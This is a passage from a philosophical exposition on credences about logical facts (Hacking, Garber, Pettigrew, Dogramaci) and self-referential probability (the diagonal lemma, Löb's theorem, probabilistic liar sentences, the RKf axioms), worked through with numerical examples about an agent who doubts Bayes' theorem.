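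The correction can't persuade someone who has no trust in probabilistic reasoning, because using it to defend that reasoning is rule-circular. It also doesn't give her a value for β if she doubts the calculus itself. One participant in the 2010 discussion admitted that he didn't know how to compute his beliefs on the supposition that Bayesianism was false. In that case she might fall back on rough habits of judgment, but she would have to choose a number for them without a theory of how to do so.

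## Theories that allow credences about logical facts

The standard axioms require certainty about every logical fact, so the doubter's credence of 0.95 in B has violated them from the start. Several philosophers have weakened or replaced the axioms so that someone like her can be rational. Their theories differ on which logical facts she may doubt and how she should update her credences when she learns one.

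Distant digits of π show why a weaker standard is attractive. Someone who can't compute the trillionth digit could reasonably have a credence of 1/10 that it is a 2, but the standard axioms allow only 0 or 1. Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* discusses a person who has to risk money on such a digit. To comply with the standard theory, she would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

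### Possibilities a person has not ruled out

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible situation, so a Dutch book argument depends on which situations count as possible. If only logically possible situations count, anyone whose credence in a theorem is below 1 faces a sure loss. Hacking counts every situation that the person has not yet ruled out, including some that are logically impossible. On his view, someone who hasn't worked out whether there are infinitely many primes can bet either way without facing a sure loss.

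Pettigrew defends the change by comparing logical ignorance with other kinds of ignorance. Nobody thinks a bet is irrational just because it loses. Suppose a woman bets that the activist Stokely Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and that Kwame Ture was not. Carmichael and Ture were the same man, so she can't win. But if she doesn't know this, she has made no mistake that she could have recognized from what she knew. Pettigrew thinks someone who bets against an unfamiliar theorem can be in the same position.

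In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2018) paraphrases Hacking's replacements for the usual probability axioms. If you know that p, your credence in p should be 1. If you know that p and q are incompatible, your credence in "p or q" should be the sum of your credences in each. A person has to satisfy these rules only for the logical facts she knows.

In Pettigrew's version, each remaining possibility makes every sentence the person considers either true or false, and her credences must be a weighted average of those truth values (1 for true and 0 for false). Suppose she considers three sentences, p, q and r, and r is in fact the sentence "p or q". What the theory requires of her depends on how much of this she has noticed:

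| What she has learned | Possibilities left | What her credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | No constraint beyond lying between 0 and 1 |
| r is "p or q" | 4 | r is at least as likely as p and as q, and no more likely than their sum |
| p and q are also incompatible | 3 | The credence in r is the sum of the credences in p and q |

Learning means ruling out possibilities. If the person already has a credence in the sentence she learns, she conditionalizes on it as usual. But before she notices that r is the sentence "p or q", she may have no credence in that claim. For such cases, Pettigrew proposes a rule he calls superconditionalization. Under this rule, the person gives the possibilities weights that fit her present credences, removes the weight of those she has ruled out, and rescales the rest.

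Suppose she knows that r is "p or q" and has credences of 1/4 in p, 2/3 in q and 3/4 in r. The only weights that fit are 2/12 for p and q together, 1/12 for p alone, 6/12 for q alone and 3/12 for neither. If she then discovers that p and q can't both be true, she removes the 2/12 and divides the other weights by their sum, 10/12. Her new credences are 1/10 in p, 6/10 in q and 7/10 in r, which satisfy the stricter constraint in the last row of the table.

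On this theory, the doubter's 0.95 is permissible as long as she hasn't ruled out that B is false. If she works through the proof and follows every step, she rules that out and should become certain. But the proof checker's verdict of "invalid" is compatible with B being either true or false, so she should conditionalize on it, as she did before.

Pettigrew argues that the theory still places requirements on people, depending on what they have done, even though any logical truth could be one that somebody hasn't yet seen. He has often proved "if (if p then q), then (if not q then not p)" while teaching logic, so he would be irrational to doubt it, although a beginner might not be.

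### Implications as unanalysed sentences

The philosopher Clark Glymour had argued that Bayesians can't explain how old evidence supports a new theory, as Mercury's orbit did when Einstein calculated it from general relativity, because conditionalizing on something already certain changes nothing. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* attributes this problem to the assumption of logical omniscience. Bayesians had usually accepted that assumption as a harmless idealisation for studying how people learn from observation, but Garber thought cases like Einstein's showed that it distorts even that. He also thought it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above one million when we wouldn't say the same of someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

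He first considered letting people have incoherent credences and repair them as they learn more logic. On learning that H implies E, a person would set her credence in E given H to 1 and restore coherence in some way. But this doesn't tell her what to think of H. Suppose her credence is 0.4 in H and 0.3 in "H and E". She has to make the two equal, which she could do by lowering the first to 0.3, raising the second to 0.4, or moving both to 0.6. In Einstein's case the repair would change nothing, because Einstein was already certain of E, so his credence in E given H was already 1.

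Garber's solution was to let a person also have credences in sentences of the form "H implies E", and to treat each one as an unanalysed unit. Bayesians already treat hypotheses this way in ordinary applications. A doctor calculating the probability of a diagnosis, for example, represents "the patient has the disease" by a single letter and ignores its grammar. Garber compared this use of Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a person enters only the sentences that matter for her problem. He contrasted it with trying to build a scientific robot that reasons in one language capable of expressing all of science.

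A possible situation is then any assignment of true and false to the units. The axioms require certainty only about truth-functional tautologies, which are sentences that are true under every assignment, such as "H implies E, or H does not imply E". This requirement is called Boolean omniscience. "H implies E" is not a tautology in this language, whatever it means, so the person can have any credence in it.

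Suppose Einstein was certain of the drift in Mercury's orbit (E) before he knew whether his theory (H) implied it, and had these credences:

| | H implies E | H does not imply E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

When he completes the calculation, he conditionalizes on a logical fact in the ordinary way. He crosses out the right-hand column, and his credence in H rises from 0.3 to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

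If "implies" were just a label, the person could be certain of H and of "H implies E" while doubting E. Garber therefore added a condition. For any sentences A and C,

P(A and C and "A implies C") = P(A and "A implies C")

In other words, the person gives no credence to the combination in which A is true, A implies C, and C is false. As one would hope, if she becomes certain that A implies C, her credence in C given A is therefore 1. If she learns that A implies two sentences that contradict each other, her credence in A falls to 0.

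Garber proved that someone can satisfy this condition and still have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every sentence of the form "A implies C", except where A is a tautology and C a contradiction. She could even doubt that A implies A. The condition covers only one of the many things people know about implication.

Some people think no special sentences are needed. *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, an online post, argues that a Bayesian can play poker or predict the colour of the next ball from an urn without a credence of 1 in Fermat's last theorem, because her probabilities don't cover that theorem. But as one reader answered, she then has no credence in the theorem at all. Another reader considered Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that might have produced the data. One such program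 searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and prints the data if it finds one. Knowing whether that program fits the data requires knowing whether the theorem is true. An agent with a sufficiently general set of hypotheses therefore can't avoid mathematical questions, and Garber's added sentences let it be unsure about them.

### Learning that the axioms imply Bayes' theorem

Garber's method applies directly to the doubter. Let K be the axioms of probability together with the arithmetic that the proof of B uses. She is certain of K, and her credence that K implies B is 0.9. By Garber's condition,

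P(K and B and "K implies B") = P(K and "K implies B") = 0.9

The last step holds because she is certain of K. B is true throughout that 0.9, so her credence in B must be at least 0.9. It can be higher, because a mathematical statement may be true without following from a given set of axioms, and she may suspect that her axioms are too weak. Her credence of 0.95 fits if she thinks B has an even chance of being true in that case:

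| | K implies B | K does not imply B |
|---|---|---|
| B is true | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B is false | 0 | 0.05 |

When she follows the proof and sees that K implies B, she crosses out the right-hand column. Her new credence in B is 0.90/0.90, or 1. If she somehow became certain that K did not imply B, her credence would fall to 0.5.

The empty cell accounts for the whole effect. Without Garber's condition, she could put some credence in that cell, and she might then remain unsure of B even after seeing the proof. The condition requires only that she treat "implies" as licensing modus ponens, so she need not have noticed anything about K or B in particular.

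### Satisfying the instances while doubting the generalisation

Throughout this example, the doubter's credences obey Bayes' theorem. Take B itself as the hypothesis and "K implies B" as the evidence. Her credence in the evidence given the hypothesis is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. The theorem gives

0.947 × 0.95 / 0.90 = 1

which is the value she reached by crossing out a column. The same holds for any pair of sentences in her language with credences above 0. "X and Y" is true under exactly the same assignments as "Y and X", so Boolean omniscience requires her to give them the same credence, and the formula follows by arithmetic.

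So all her credences can fit the formula while she is only 95% sure that it holds in general, without inconsistency. Each instance concerns only a few of her credences, whereas B is about all probability functions, most of which are nobody's credences. In Garber's language, B is also a single unit with no visible connection to her credences.

This result depends on Boolean omniscience, and Hacking's more permissive approach doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a person hasn't noticed that "H and E" and "E and H" always have the same truth value. On Pettigrew's version, she may have credences of 0.3 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If her credence in each of H and E is 0.5, her credence in H given E could be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and her credence in E given H could be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Bayes' theorem requires these conditional credences to be equal, because her credences in H and E are equal. She therefore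 violates an instance of the theorem, but on this theory the violation isn't irrational until she notices the equivalence.

### Credences that depend on the reasoning done so far

A theory can also restrict the sentences that a person reasons with. According to Pettigrew, the philosopher Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal confines her logical reasoning at a given time to a limited language. If her language contains the axioms and B but not P(H|E)P(E) = P(H and E), a step in the proof of B, she can't complete the proof in that language. A theory of this kind can therefore let her doubt B while requiring her to be certain of whatever she can derive there. She learns by adding sentences to the language. Once she adds the missing step, she can complete the proof and should be certain of B. Pettigrew prefers not to tie rationality to any particular language or length of proof, since people learn logical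 facts in many ways.

Dogramaci departs further from the probability axioms. He complains that Bayesians ignore the distinction between having good support for an opinion and holding it for good reasons. Someone who has read a sound study showing that coffee is healthy has support for believing it, but her belief isn't rational if she bases it on wishful thinking. Similarly, the axioms of arithmetic may support Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares, but a person who believes those axioms can't rationally leap to the theorem. She needs to derive it in small steps or hear it from someone trustworthy.

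On this view, a credence is rational if the reasoning that led to it followed correct rules. Dogramaci suggests several. If you know p, or grasp a proof of it, you may adopt credence 1 in it. If you know that p and q are incompatible, you may set your credence in "p or q" to the sum of your credences in each. If your credence in p is x and your credence in q given p is y, you may set your credence in "p and q" to xy. The rules permit these conclusions rather than require them, because drawing every available conclusion would fill your mind with trivialities. They do require a conclusion when you are, or ought to be, interested in it.

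Bayes' theorem isn't among the basic rules. Dogramaci thinks people should obey it only because they can justify it with simpler ones, such as the rule for "and", and that requiring people always to obey it would be too demanding. He shows how short the justification is with an example. Half the cars on a road are red, and a sixth of the red cars are BMWs, so a twelfth of all the cars are red BMWs. A quarter of the cars are BMWs and a third of those are red, which also gives a twelfth. A student who sees why the two calculations must agree has understood the core of the theorem. Dogramaci cites research by Liqi Zhu and Gerd Gigerenzer in which even young children reasoned well in accordance with the theorem when they could think about frequencies.

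The doubter's credence of 0.95 is therefore rational if she reached it properly, perhaps by trusting a teacher who is nearly always right. Once she understands the proof and cares about the answer, she should normally become certain. If she later forgets the proof, she can stay certain, because Dogramaci requires people to remember their conclusions but not their premises.

The theory gives less help when its rules support different changes. Suppose a woman knows that at most one of Smith and Jones will get a job. Her credence is 1/3 that Smith will get it and 1/3 that Jones will, but only 1/2 that one of them will. She could raise the 1/2 to 2/3, or lower the other two credences until they add up to 1/2. Dogramaci says he doesn't know in general which change to make, just as he doesn't know exactly when someone who finds a conclusion incredible should give up a premise. The doubter faces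 this choice when an eminent mathematician rejects B and she can't find a fault in the proof.

### How much logic a person ought to work out

One worry is that if people may doubt whatever they haven't worked out, laziness excuses any amount of ignorance. Pettigrew, following Hacking, answers this with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose a person can get some information before making a decision, and would conditionalize on it. By her present credences, the expected value of deciding with the information is at least as high as that of deciding without it, and higher if she gives some credence to learning something that would change her choice. So she ought to get the information whenever the expected gain outweighs the time, effort or money it takes.

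Suppose someone offers the doubter a bet that pays her $10 if B is true and costs her $100 if it is false. At a credence of 0.95 she expects to gain 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $100 = $4.50, so she would accept. If she could first check whether B is true, she would accept only if it were, and her expected gain would be 0.95 × $10 = $9.50. Checking is therefore worth up to $5 to her. The proof takes two lines, so a person who knows some algebra would have little reason to bet without reading it. Someone who would have to learn algebra first might reasonably bet without checking.

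The theorem also has a version for accuracy. The doubter's expected squared error about B is currently 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, and a conclusive check would reduce it to 0. How much effort the check is worth depends on how much she values accuracy.

This is a plausible account of when ignorance is blameworthy, but it relies on the person's own estimate of what she would gain. If she is already certain of a false theorem, she sees no value in checking it. Estimating the gain also takes time and thought, and she can't keep asking whether each further estimate is worthwhile.

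Other philosophers think that the effort reasoning takes doesn't affect what ideal rationality requires. Declan Smithies, for example, defends what he calls the Asymmetry Thesis, that rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic but not about empirical matters. Pettigrew describes this as a view based on reasons. If the truth of a tautology gives everyone reason to believe it, and people should believe whatever they have reason to believe, then they should believe every tautology. On this view, the doubter has conclusive reason to be certain of B even if she has never seen a proof. Her credence of 0.95 therefore falls short of ideal rationality, even if it is sensible for someone with her limitations.

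Dogramaci objects that he can't see why an ideally rational agent would be certain of the trillionth digit of π. Knowing it seems to take speed and memory, or being well informed. He is open to the part of Smithies's view on which everyone has support for credences that obey the laws of probability, including certainty about logical truths. He denies only that everyone must have those credences.

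Pettigrew reaches the Asymmetry Thesis by a different argument, and only for ideal agents. If an agent could reason without using any resources, then by Good's theorem it should work out every logical truth. Observations might still use resources, so the agent could remain ignorant of how many books a library holds. This explains why logical omniscience seems a natural standard for an ideal agent without implying that people ought to meet it.

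### Where the conditional credences come from

In all these theories, a person uses her existing credences to respond to logical facts. But a person who hasn't proved an implication has no proof of how likely other claims are if the implication holds or if it fails. She has to guess these probabilities, and her guesses can matter more than anything the theory requires.

The doubter's table contains a guess of this sort. She gave B an even chance of being true if K doesn't imply it. Garber's condition fixes her credence in B at 1 if K implies it, but leaves the other case open. Suppose her proof checker's verdict depends only on whether K implies B, with the same error rates as before. After "invalid", her credence that K implies B is

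0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.087

Her credence in B is then this figure plus her guess multiplied by the remaining 0.913:

| Guessed credence in B if K does not imply it | Credence in B before the verdict | Credence in B after "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Three people who nearly agreed beforehand end up far apart, and nothing in Garber's theory favours one of them.

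Einstein's case has the same weakness. If his credences had been 0.1 and 0.2 in the top row of the table and 0.3 and 0.4 in the bottom row, he would still have started at 0.3 in H, but learning that H implied E would have lowered this to 0.25. Garber's condition allows both sets of credences. Fully explaining why old evidence supports a new theory requires a reason why the first set is more reasonable, and later writers have tried to supply one. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that Garber's solution and its successors have serious internal difficulties, and that no approach of this type can solve the problem. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* examines two proposals from 2015, one by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson and one by Jan Sprenger, in which the theory may explain the evidence without strictly implying it, and concludes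 that they are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. These criticisms concern confirmation in science and don't affect the derivation about B, which needs only Garber's condition and certainty about K.

Superconditionalization also permits very different responses to the same discovery. Suppose a person has credences of 0.6 in p and 0.5 in r, and then discovers that p implies r. She must rule out the possibility that p is true and r false, but her two credences don't determine how much weight she gave it. Pettigrew's rule allows her to have given both sentences being true a weight of 0.5, which makes her new credence in each about 0.56, or a weight of 0.1, which makes her new credence 0.2 in p and 1 in r.

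In an online discussion, one critic argued that people don't have these weights at all. A person might say there is a 98% chance that California will be a US state in 2100 and, when asked separately, a 98% chance that the United States will exist then. She knows that the first implies the second but didn't think of it. Another participant suggested treating the two answers as independent and then conditionalizing on the implication. Independence gives "California is a state but the United States doesn't exist" a probability of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. Ruling out that case and rescaling gives 97.96% for California and 99.96% for the United States, which at least makes the United States the more likely of the two.

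The critic replied that nobody ever believed the starting numbers. If the person had asked herself whether she accepted the 0.0196, she would have noticed the implication at once. It would be more accurate to say that she had left that cell blank than that she had put 0.0196 in it. Independence also gives odd results in longer chains. If she starts with a credence of 0.7 in each of ten sentences, each of which implies the next, and conditionalizes on all nine implications, her credence in the last sentence rises to 0.99988, although she has learned nothing about the world.

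The critic also described a person who reasonably calls one event "very likely", a second "pretty likely", and the two together "pretty likely". If she translates these into 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8, her credence that the second event happens without the first is 0, though she never meant to call that impossible. She can correct the numbers, but because she knows so many logical facts, she will keep finding more that need correcting.

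This objection is strong against the claim that people already have complete credences about logic and need only consult them, but weaker against using the theories as Garber intended, to treat a small problem involving a few sentences. Priors about diseases and coins also start as guesses, and people improve them by looking at records. The doubter could ask how often well-established theorems have turned out to be true after their proofs failed, and use that figure for the open cell in her table. She can't do this for every pair of mathematical sentences, but she doesn't need to if she only wants a credence in B.

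### Whether Boolean omniscience is still too much

Garber's theory lets an agent doubt any implication but requires her to be certain of every tautology. It therefore can't describe Pettigrew's student, who needed a truth table to convince herself of Peirce's Law. No machine can meet the requirement either once the number of atomic sentences is large. A truth table for 50 atomic sentences has 2⁵⁰ rows, or about 10¹⁵, and a computer that checked a million rows a second would take more than 35 years to finish. Other methods are often much faster, but no known method is fast in every case.

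The requirement also has an odd consequence. Let L be the middle line of the proof of B, and suppose that the doubter is certain of K, of "K implies L" and of "L implies B". Garber's condition then requires her to be certain of L, and so of B, even if she has never put the two steps together. Yet it allows her a credence of only 0.9 in "K implies B", because it doesn't require her to treat implication as transitive.

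Pettigrew considers a similar objection to his own theory. It seems harsh to require a person to be certain of a sentence if she hasn't realised that it is true in every possibility she has left. He replies that she can't fail to realise this, because her own thinking must have ruled out every possibility in which the sentence is false, and she couldn't have done that without noticing.

That reply seems too quick, because the student learning truth tables already knows what "if" means. If this knowledge rules out every possibility in which a conditional has the wrong truth value for its parts, then Peirce's Law is true in all the remaining possibilities, and she should have been certain of it before she drew the table. To avoid calling her earlier uncertainty irrational, Pettigrew has to say that the student rules those possibilities out only as she applies her knowledge, one row at a time.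 This is sensible, but it makes what rationality requires of her depend on which steps she has taken, as Dogramaci's view does.

Dogramaci's theory escapes the objection most easily, since it doesn't require anyone to accept a tautology they haven't thought about. But it places far fewer constraints on a person's credences at any given moment, and he says he has stated only a few of the rules explicitly. Garber had a similar reason for rejecting approaches that give up coherence. Bayesians could then say little about what a rational person's credences look like before the end of inquiry.

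The doubter can easily meet the requirement of Boolean omniscience. Her problem involves three units, K, B and "K implies B", so their truth table has eight rows. She can check in a minute that her credences respect every tautology built from these units. The requirement becomes unrealistic for an agent with credences about all of mathematics, but Garber did not intend his hand-held calculator for such an agent.

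## Sentences about one's own credences

The doubter treated B as a single letter when she used Garber's method. Written out in full, B is about fractions and probability functions and doesn't mention anyone's credences. It stays true whether she gives it a credence of 0.95, 1/6 or 0. Her case is circular only in its method, because she may use the theorem to decide how confident to be in it.

The content of the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 1/2" is circular, because an agent's credence in it determines whether it is true. An agent can't easily avoid such sentences once it can describe its own updating. To state that all her credences obey Bayes' theorem, for example, the doubter needs a symbol for her own credences and a way to talk about every sentence she has a credence in, including sentences that contain that symbol.

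Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, considers two ways to prevent self-reference. One is a hierarchy of languages, in which each language can describe only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. The other treats "the probability that … is at least 1/2" like "not", which attaches to one sentence at a time. Neither can easily express a claim about all sentences at once, such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some credence strictly between 0 and 1" or the doubter's claim about all her credences.

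Self-reference can also arise by accident. Suppose a candidate, Smith, remarks during the campaign that he isn't confident of anything the next Prime Minister says that day. If Smith becomes Prime Minister, his remark was partly about itself, though nobody could tell this from its grammar.

### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma states that for any property expressible in a theory containing arithmetic, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. The sentence doesn't need a word like "this" or "my". Serény begins by building such a sentence in ordinary language in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*.

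Take a phrase with a gap marked by x, such as "x is short". To apply the phrase to itself, put its own quotation in the gap, which gives "'x is short' is short". Now choose any property p, and let s be the phrase

the result of applying x to itself has property p.

Applying s to itself gives the sentence

the result of applying s to itself has property p.

The sentence is about the result of applying s to itself. Since the sentence is that result, it is about itself, and it is true exactly when it has property p.

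In arithmetic, code numbers replace quotations. Let φ(x) be a formula that expresses the property.

1. Let f be the function that takes the code of a formula with one gap, puts that number into the gap, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. A computer can calculate f, and PA can represent any function that a computer can calculate.
2. Let η(x) be the formula φ(f(x)), and let n be the code of η.
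3. Let D be the sentence η(n). By the definition of η, it is provably equivalent to φ(f(n)).
4. f(n) is the code of the sentence we get by putting n into the gap in η. That sentence is D, so D is provably equivalent to φ(the code of D).

### Truth and provability

Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth follows in a few lines. Suppose a theory containing arithmetic had a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A in its language, the theory could prove

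True("A") if and only if A.

Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "not True(x)" gives a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "not True('L')". By the supposition, L is also provably equivalent to "True('L')". So L is equivalent to its own negation, and the theory is inconsistent. A language that contains arithmetic therefore cannot contain a definition of truth for its own sentences, though a richer language may contain one.

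Provability is different. PA does contain a formula for "provable in PA", because proofs are finite and a machine can check them. Kurt Gödel used a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not provable, and showed that PA can't prove it if PA is consistent. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) recounts that Leon Henkin asked in the early 1950s whether sentences equivalent to the claim that they are provable are in fact provable. Martin Löb showed that they all are.

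Löb's theorem is that if PA can prove "if A is provable in PA, then A", then PA can prove A. Henkin's sentences are a special case, and so is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA is consistent exactly when it can't prove "0 = 1", so the claim that PA is consistent amounts to "if 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1". If PA could prove that claim, then by Löb's theorem it could prove 0 = 1. So PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, and the same holds for stronger theories of this kind.

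This limits how far someone who reasons in PA can trust her own proofs. She can prove "if I can prove this sentence, it is true" only for sentences she can already prove, and for those she doesn't need the assurance.

### The probabilistic liar

Now add a symbol P for the agent's own credences to the language. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to

P(λ) < 1/2.

A probabilistic liar is a sentence equivalent to the claim that one's own credence in it is below some threshold. Let λ be such a sentence with threshold 1/2. Suppose the agent is coherent, so that it gives λ and "P(λ) < 1/2" the same credence, and has perfect introspection, so that it is certain whether its credence in λ is below 1/2.

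- If its credence in λ is below 1/2, it is certain of that. "P(λ) < 1/2" is equivalent to λ, so its credence in λ must be 1, which is not below 1/2.
- If its credence in λ is 1/2 or more, it is certain of that too. "P(λ) is at least 1/2" is equivalent to "not λ", so its credence in "not λ" must be 1 and its credence in λ must be 0, which is below 1/2.

Neither case is possible, so no coherent agent with perfect introspection can have a credence in λ.

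The problem remains even if the agent has a little doubt about its own credences. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) gives a version of Michael Caie's 2013 argument in which the agent only needs to be more than 50% confident about which side of 1/2 its credence in λ is on. If that credence is below 1/2, it would also have to be above 1/2. If it is at least 1/2, the agent's credences in λ and "not λ" would add up to more than 1.

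Ordinary situations can have the same structure. Bowen discusses two examples from the philosopher Hilary Greaves and alters the second to make a third. In one, James has to jump across a chasm in the Alps, and his chance of making it equals his confidence that he will. In another, Alice is up for promotion, and her boss dislikes confident people, so that if her credence in getting the promotion is x, her chance is 1 − x. In the altered version, the boss promotes her if her credence is below 1/2 and otherwise doesn't. We can compare these with the doubter's credence in B:

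| Case | Chance of truth if the credence is x | Credences that match the chance |
|---|---|---|
| The doubter and B | 1 | 1 |
| James's jump | x | Every credence |
| Alice, first version | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Alice, altered version | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | None |

On a graph of chance against credence, a matching credence is a point where the line meets the diagonal. In the first version, Alice's chance falls steadily as her confidence rises, so the line has to cross the diagonal. In the altered version, the chance drops from 1 to 0 at a single point, without meeting the diagonal. The line for B is flat, at the top of the graph. The doubter may not know where this line is, but its position doesn't depend on her credence.

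### Axioms for credences about credences

The liar shows that coherence and perfect introspection conflict. It doesn't show that probability itself becomes inconsistent when it applies to sentences about probability. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, propose a basic system called RKf that permits such sentences. It starts from a theory of the rational numbers that includes PA, and adds these principles:

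1. P gives a sentence no more than one value, which lies between 0 and 1.
2. P(not A) = 1 − P(A).
3. P(A or C) = P(A) + P(C) − P(A and C).
4. P(A or C) is at least as high as P(A) and P(C).
5. A purely mathematical sentence, which doesn't contain P, has probability 1 exactly when it is true.
6. From a proof of A, one may infer P(A) = 1.

Principle 5 makes an agent of this kind certain of every mathematical truth, so any trouble it has with its own credences doesn't come from ignorance of mathematics. Principle 6 also applies to sentences that contain P, and Cieśliński and colleagues justify it by arguing that anything provable from the principles alone is necessary and should have probability 1.

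They leave out the principle that if P(A) = 1, then A. This principle would be natural for truth but not for credence, because a person can be certain of something false. Adding it would also make the system inconsistent. Let λ₁ be a liar with threshold 1, so that λ₁ is equivalent to "P(λ₁) < 1". If P(λ₁) were 1, λ₁ would be true by the added principle, and P(λ₁) would then be below 1. So P(λ₁) is below 1. This proves λ₁, so P(λ₁) = 1 by principle 6, which is a contradiction.

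RKf is consistent, and all its theorems are true on a suitable interpretation of P over the ordinary natural numbers. A stronger system, which also applies the addition rule to infinitely many alternatives, is formally consistent, but its theorems include both the claim that some number has a certain property and the claims that 0 doesn't have it, 1 doesn't, and so on for every number. Cieśliński and colleagues regard this as almost as bad as a contradiction.

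### What an agent can prove about its own rule

An agent that reasons in RKf becomes certain of A whenever it proves A. It might want to prove this about itself in general:

(C) Whatever I prove has probability 1.

Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of RKf, including RKf itself, can prove (C) about its own proofs.

1. "0 = 1" is a false mathematical sentence, so S can prove that P(0 = 1) is 0.
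2. By (C), if "0 = 1" were provable in S, then P(0 = 1) would be 1.
3. Combining these, S can prove that "0 = 1" is not provable in S, which means that S can prove its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent.

Cieśliński and colleagues use a diagonal sentence instead of "0 = 1", but any sentence that S can refute will do.

To illustrate the result, suppose a machine stores a credence for each sentence, and its program changes the stored number to 1 whenever it finds a proof. The machine can read this program, so it can surely prove that if it ever finds a proof of "0 = 1", it will store a 1 beside that sentence. Unless it is inconsistent, it can't also prove that the number beside "0 = 1" is always 0, because it would have to rule out ever finding such a proof. The machine can verify that it follows its rule or assume that its credences are coherent, but it can't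 consistently do both in the same theory.

The doubter is in a similar position if she reasons in a fixed formal theory. She can prove B and check any particular update by counting cases, but she can't use the theory to prove both that she will be certain of everything she proves in it and that her credences will obey the axioms. This isn't evidence that her rule is faulty. Cieśliński and colleagues think that (C) should be true for any reasonable theory S, and that one should be able to add it to S as an axiom. Someone reasoning in the stronger theory could then vouch for proofs in S, but would need an even stronger theory to vouch for her own. If she proved (C) about the theory she was using, this would be worse than the fortune-teller's "Yes", because it would show that the theory was inconsistent.

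The agent might still be able to prove a weaker form of self-trust than (C), namely that its conditional credence in A, given that A is provable in S, is 1. A Bayesian would want this in order to learn from the news that a proof exists. As far as Cieśliński and colleagues know, nobody has settled whether a consistent theory can prove this about itself.

### Introspection and reflection

Cieśliński and colleagues also show that RKf is compatible with very little introspection. Suppose we add the axiom that if P(A) = 1, then P(P(A) = 1) = 1, meaning that an agent who is certain of something is also certain of being certain. The argument again uses λ₁.

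1. The equivalence between λ₁ and "P(λ₁) < 1" is provable, so the agent is certain that if P(λ₁) = 1, then λ₁ is false.
2. Suppose P(λ₁) = 1. By the new axiom the agent is certain of this, so it is also certain that λ₁ is false. Then P(λ₁) = 0, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So P(λ₁) is below 1, and this proves λ₁.
4. By principle 6, P(λ₁) = 1, which contradicts step 3.

The last step applies principle 6 to a statement the proof derived from introspection, so the argument works only if introspection is an axiom. It leaves open whether an agent could in fact always be certain of its certainties without this axiom.

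Adding the corresponding axiom about uncertainty, that an agent who is less than certain of A is certain that it is less than certain of A, also leads to a contradiction. A related principle can be added without contradiction, namely that if an agent is certain that it is certain of A, then it is certain of A.

More surprisingly, λ₁ also conflicts with a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called uncontroversial, that one's credence in A, given that one's credence in A is a, should be a. For λ₁ and a = 1, this conditional credence should be 1. But if P(λ₁) = 1, then λ₁ is false, so the conditional credence is 0. The agent can avoid this contradiction only by giving "P(λ₁) = 1" a credence of 0, which leaves the conditional credence undefined. Since "P(λ₁) = 1" is equivalent to "not λ₁", the agent's credence in λ₁ is then 1. This conclusion is itself provable, so by principle 6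 the agent is certain that P(λ₁) = 1, which contradicts its credence of 0 in that statement.

Under van Fraassen's better-known principle, one's credence in A today, given that one's credence in A tomorrow will be x, should be x. Many philosophers already thought this had exceptions. If a drug would make you confident that you can fly, expecting to take it shouldn't make you more confident now. Cieśliński and colleagues add another exception. If a person's credences will in fact stay the same until tomorrow, the principle forbids her to be certain of this today.

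### Giving up coherence

Caie responds to the liar by keeping introspection and giving up coherence. If introspection had to fail, rationality would sometimes require people to have poor access to their own minds, which he finds implausible. He also argues that the usual case for coherence, that it makes credences more accurate, points the other way here. Bowen describes his argument, which we can check by adding the squared errors of an agent's credences in λ and "not λ":

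| Credence in λ | Credence in "not λ" | λ is then | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 0 | True | 0.26 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | True | 0.52 |

The first row has the smallest error any agent can achieve, but its credences add up to 1.5. The smallest error a coherent agent can achieve is 0.50.

An agent with the credences in the first row would pay 50 cents for a bet of $1 on λ and $1 for a bet of $1 against it, and so lose 50 cents for certain. This objection is weaker than usual, because anyone who knows an agent's credence in λ also knows whether λ is true, and a bookmaker with that knowledge can take money from a coherent agent as well. But the recommended credences are strange even if nobody bets, since the agent is certain that λ is false and still gives it an even chance of being true.

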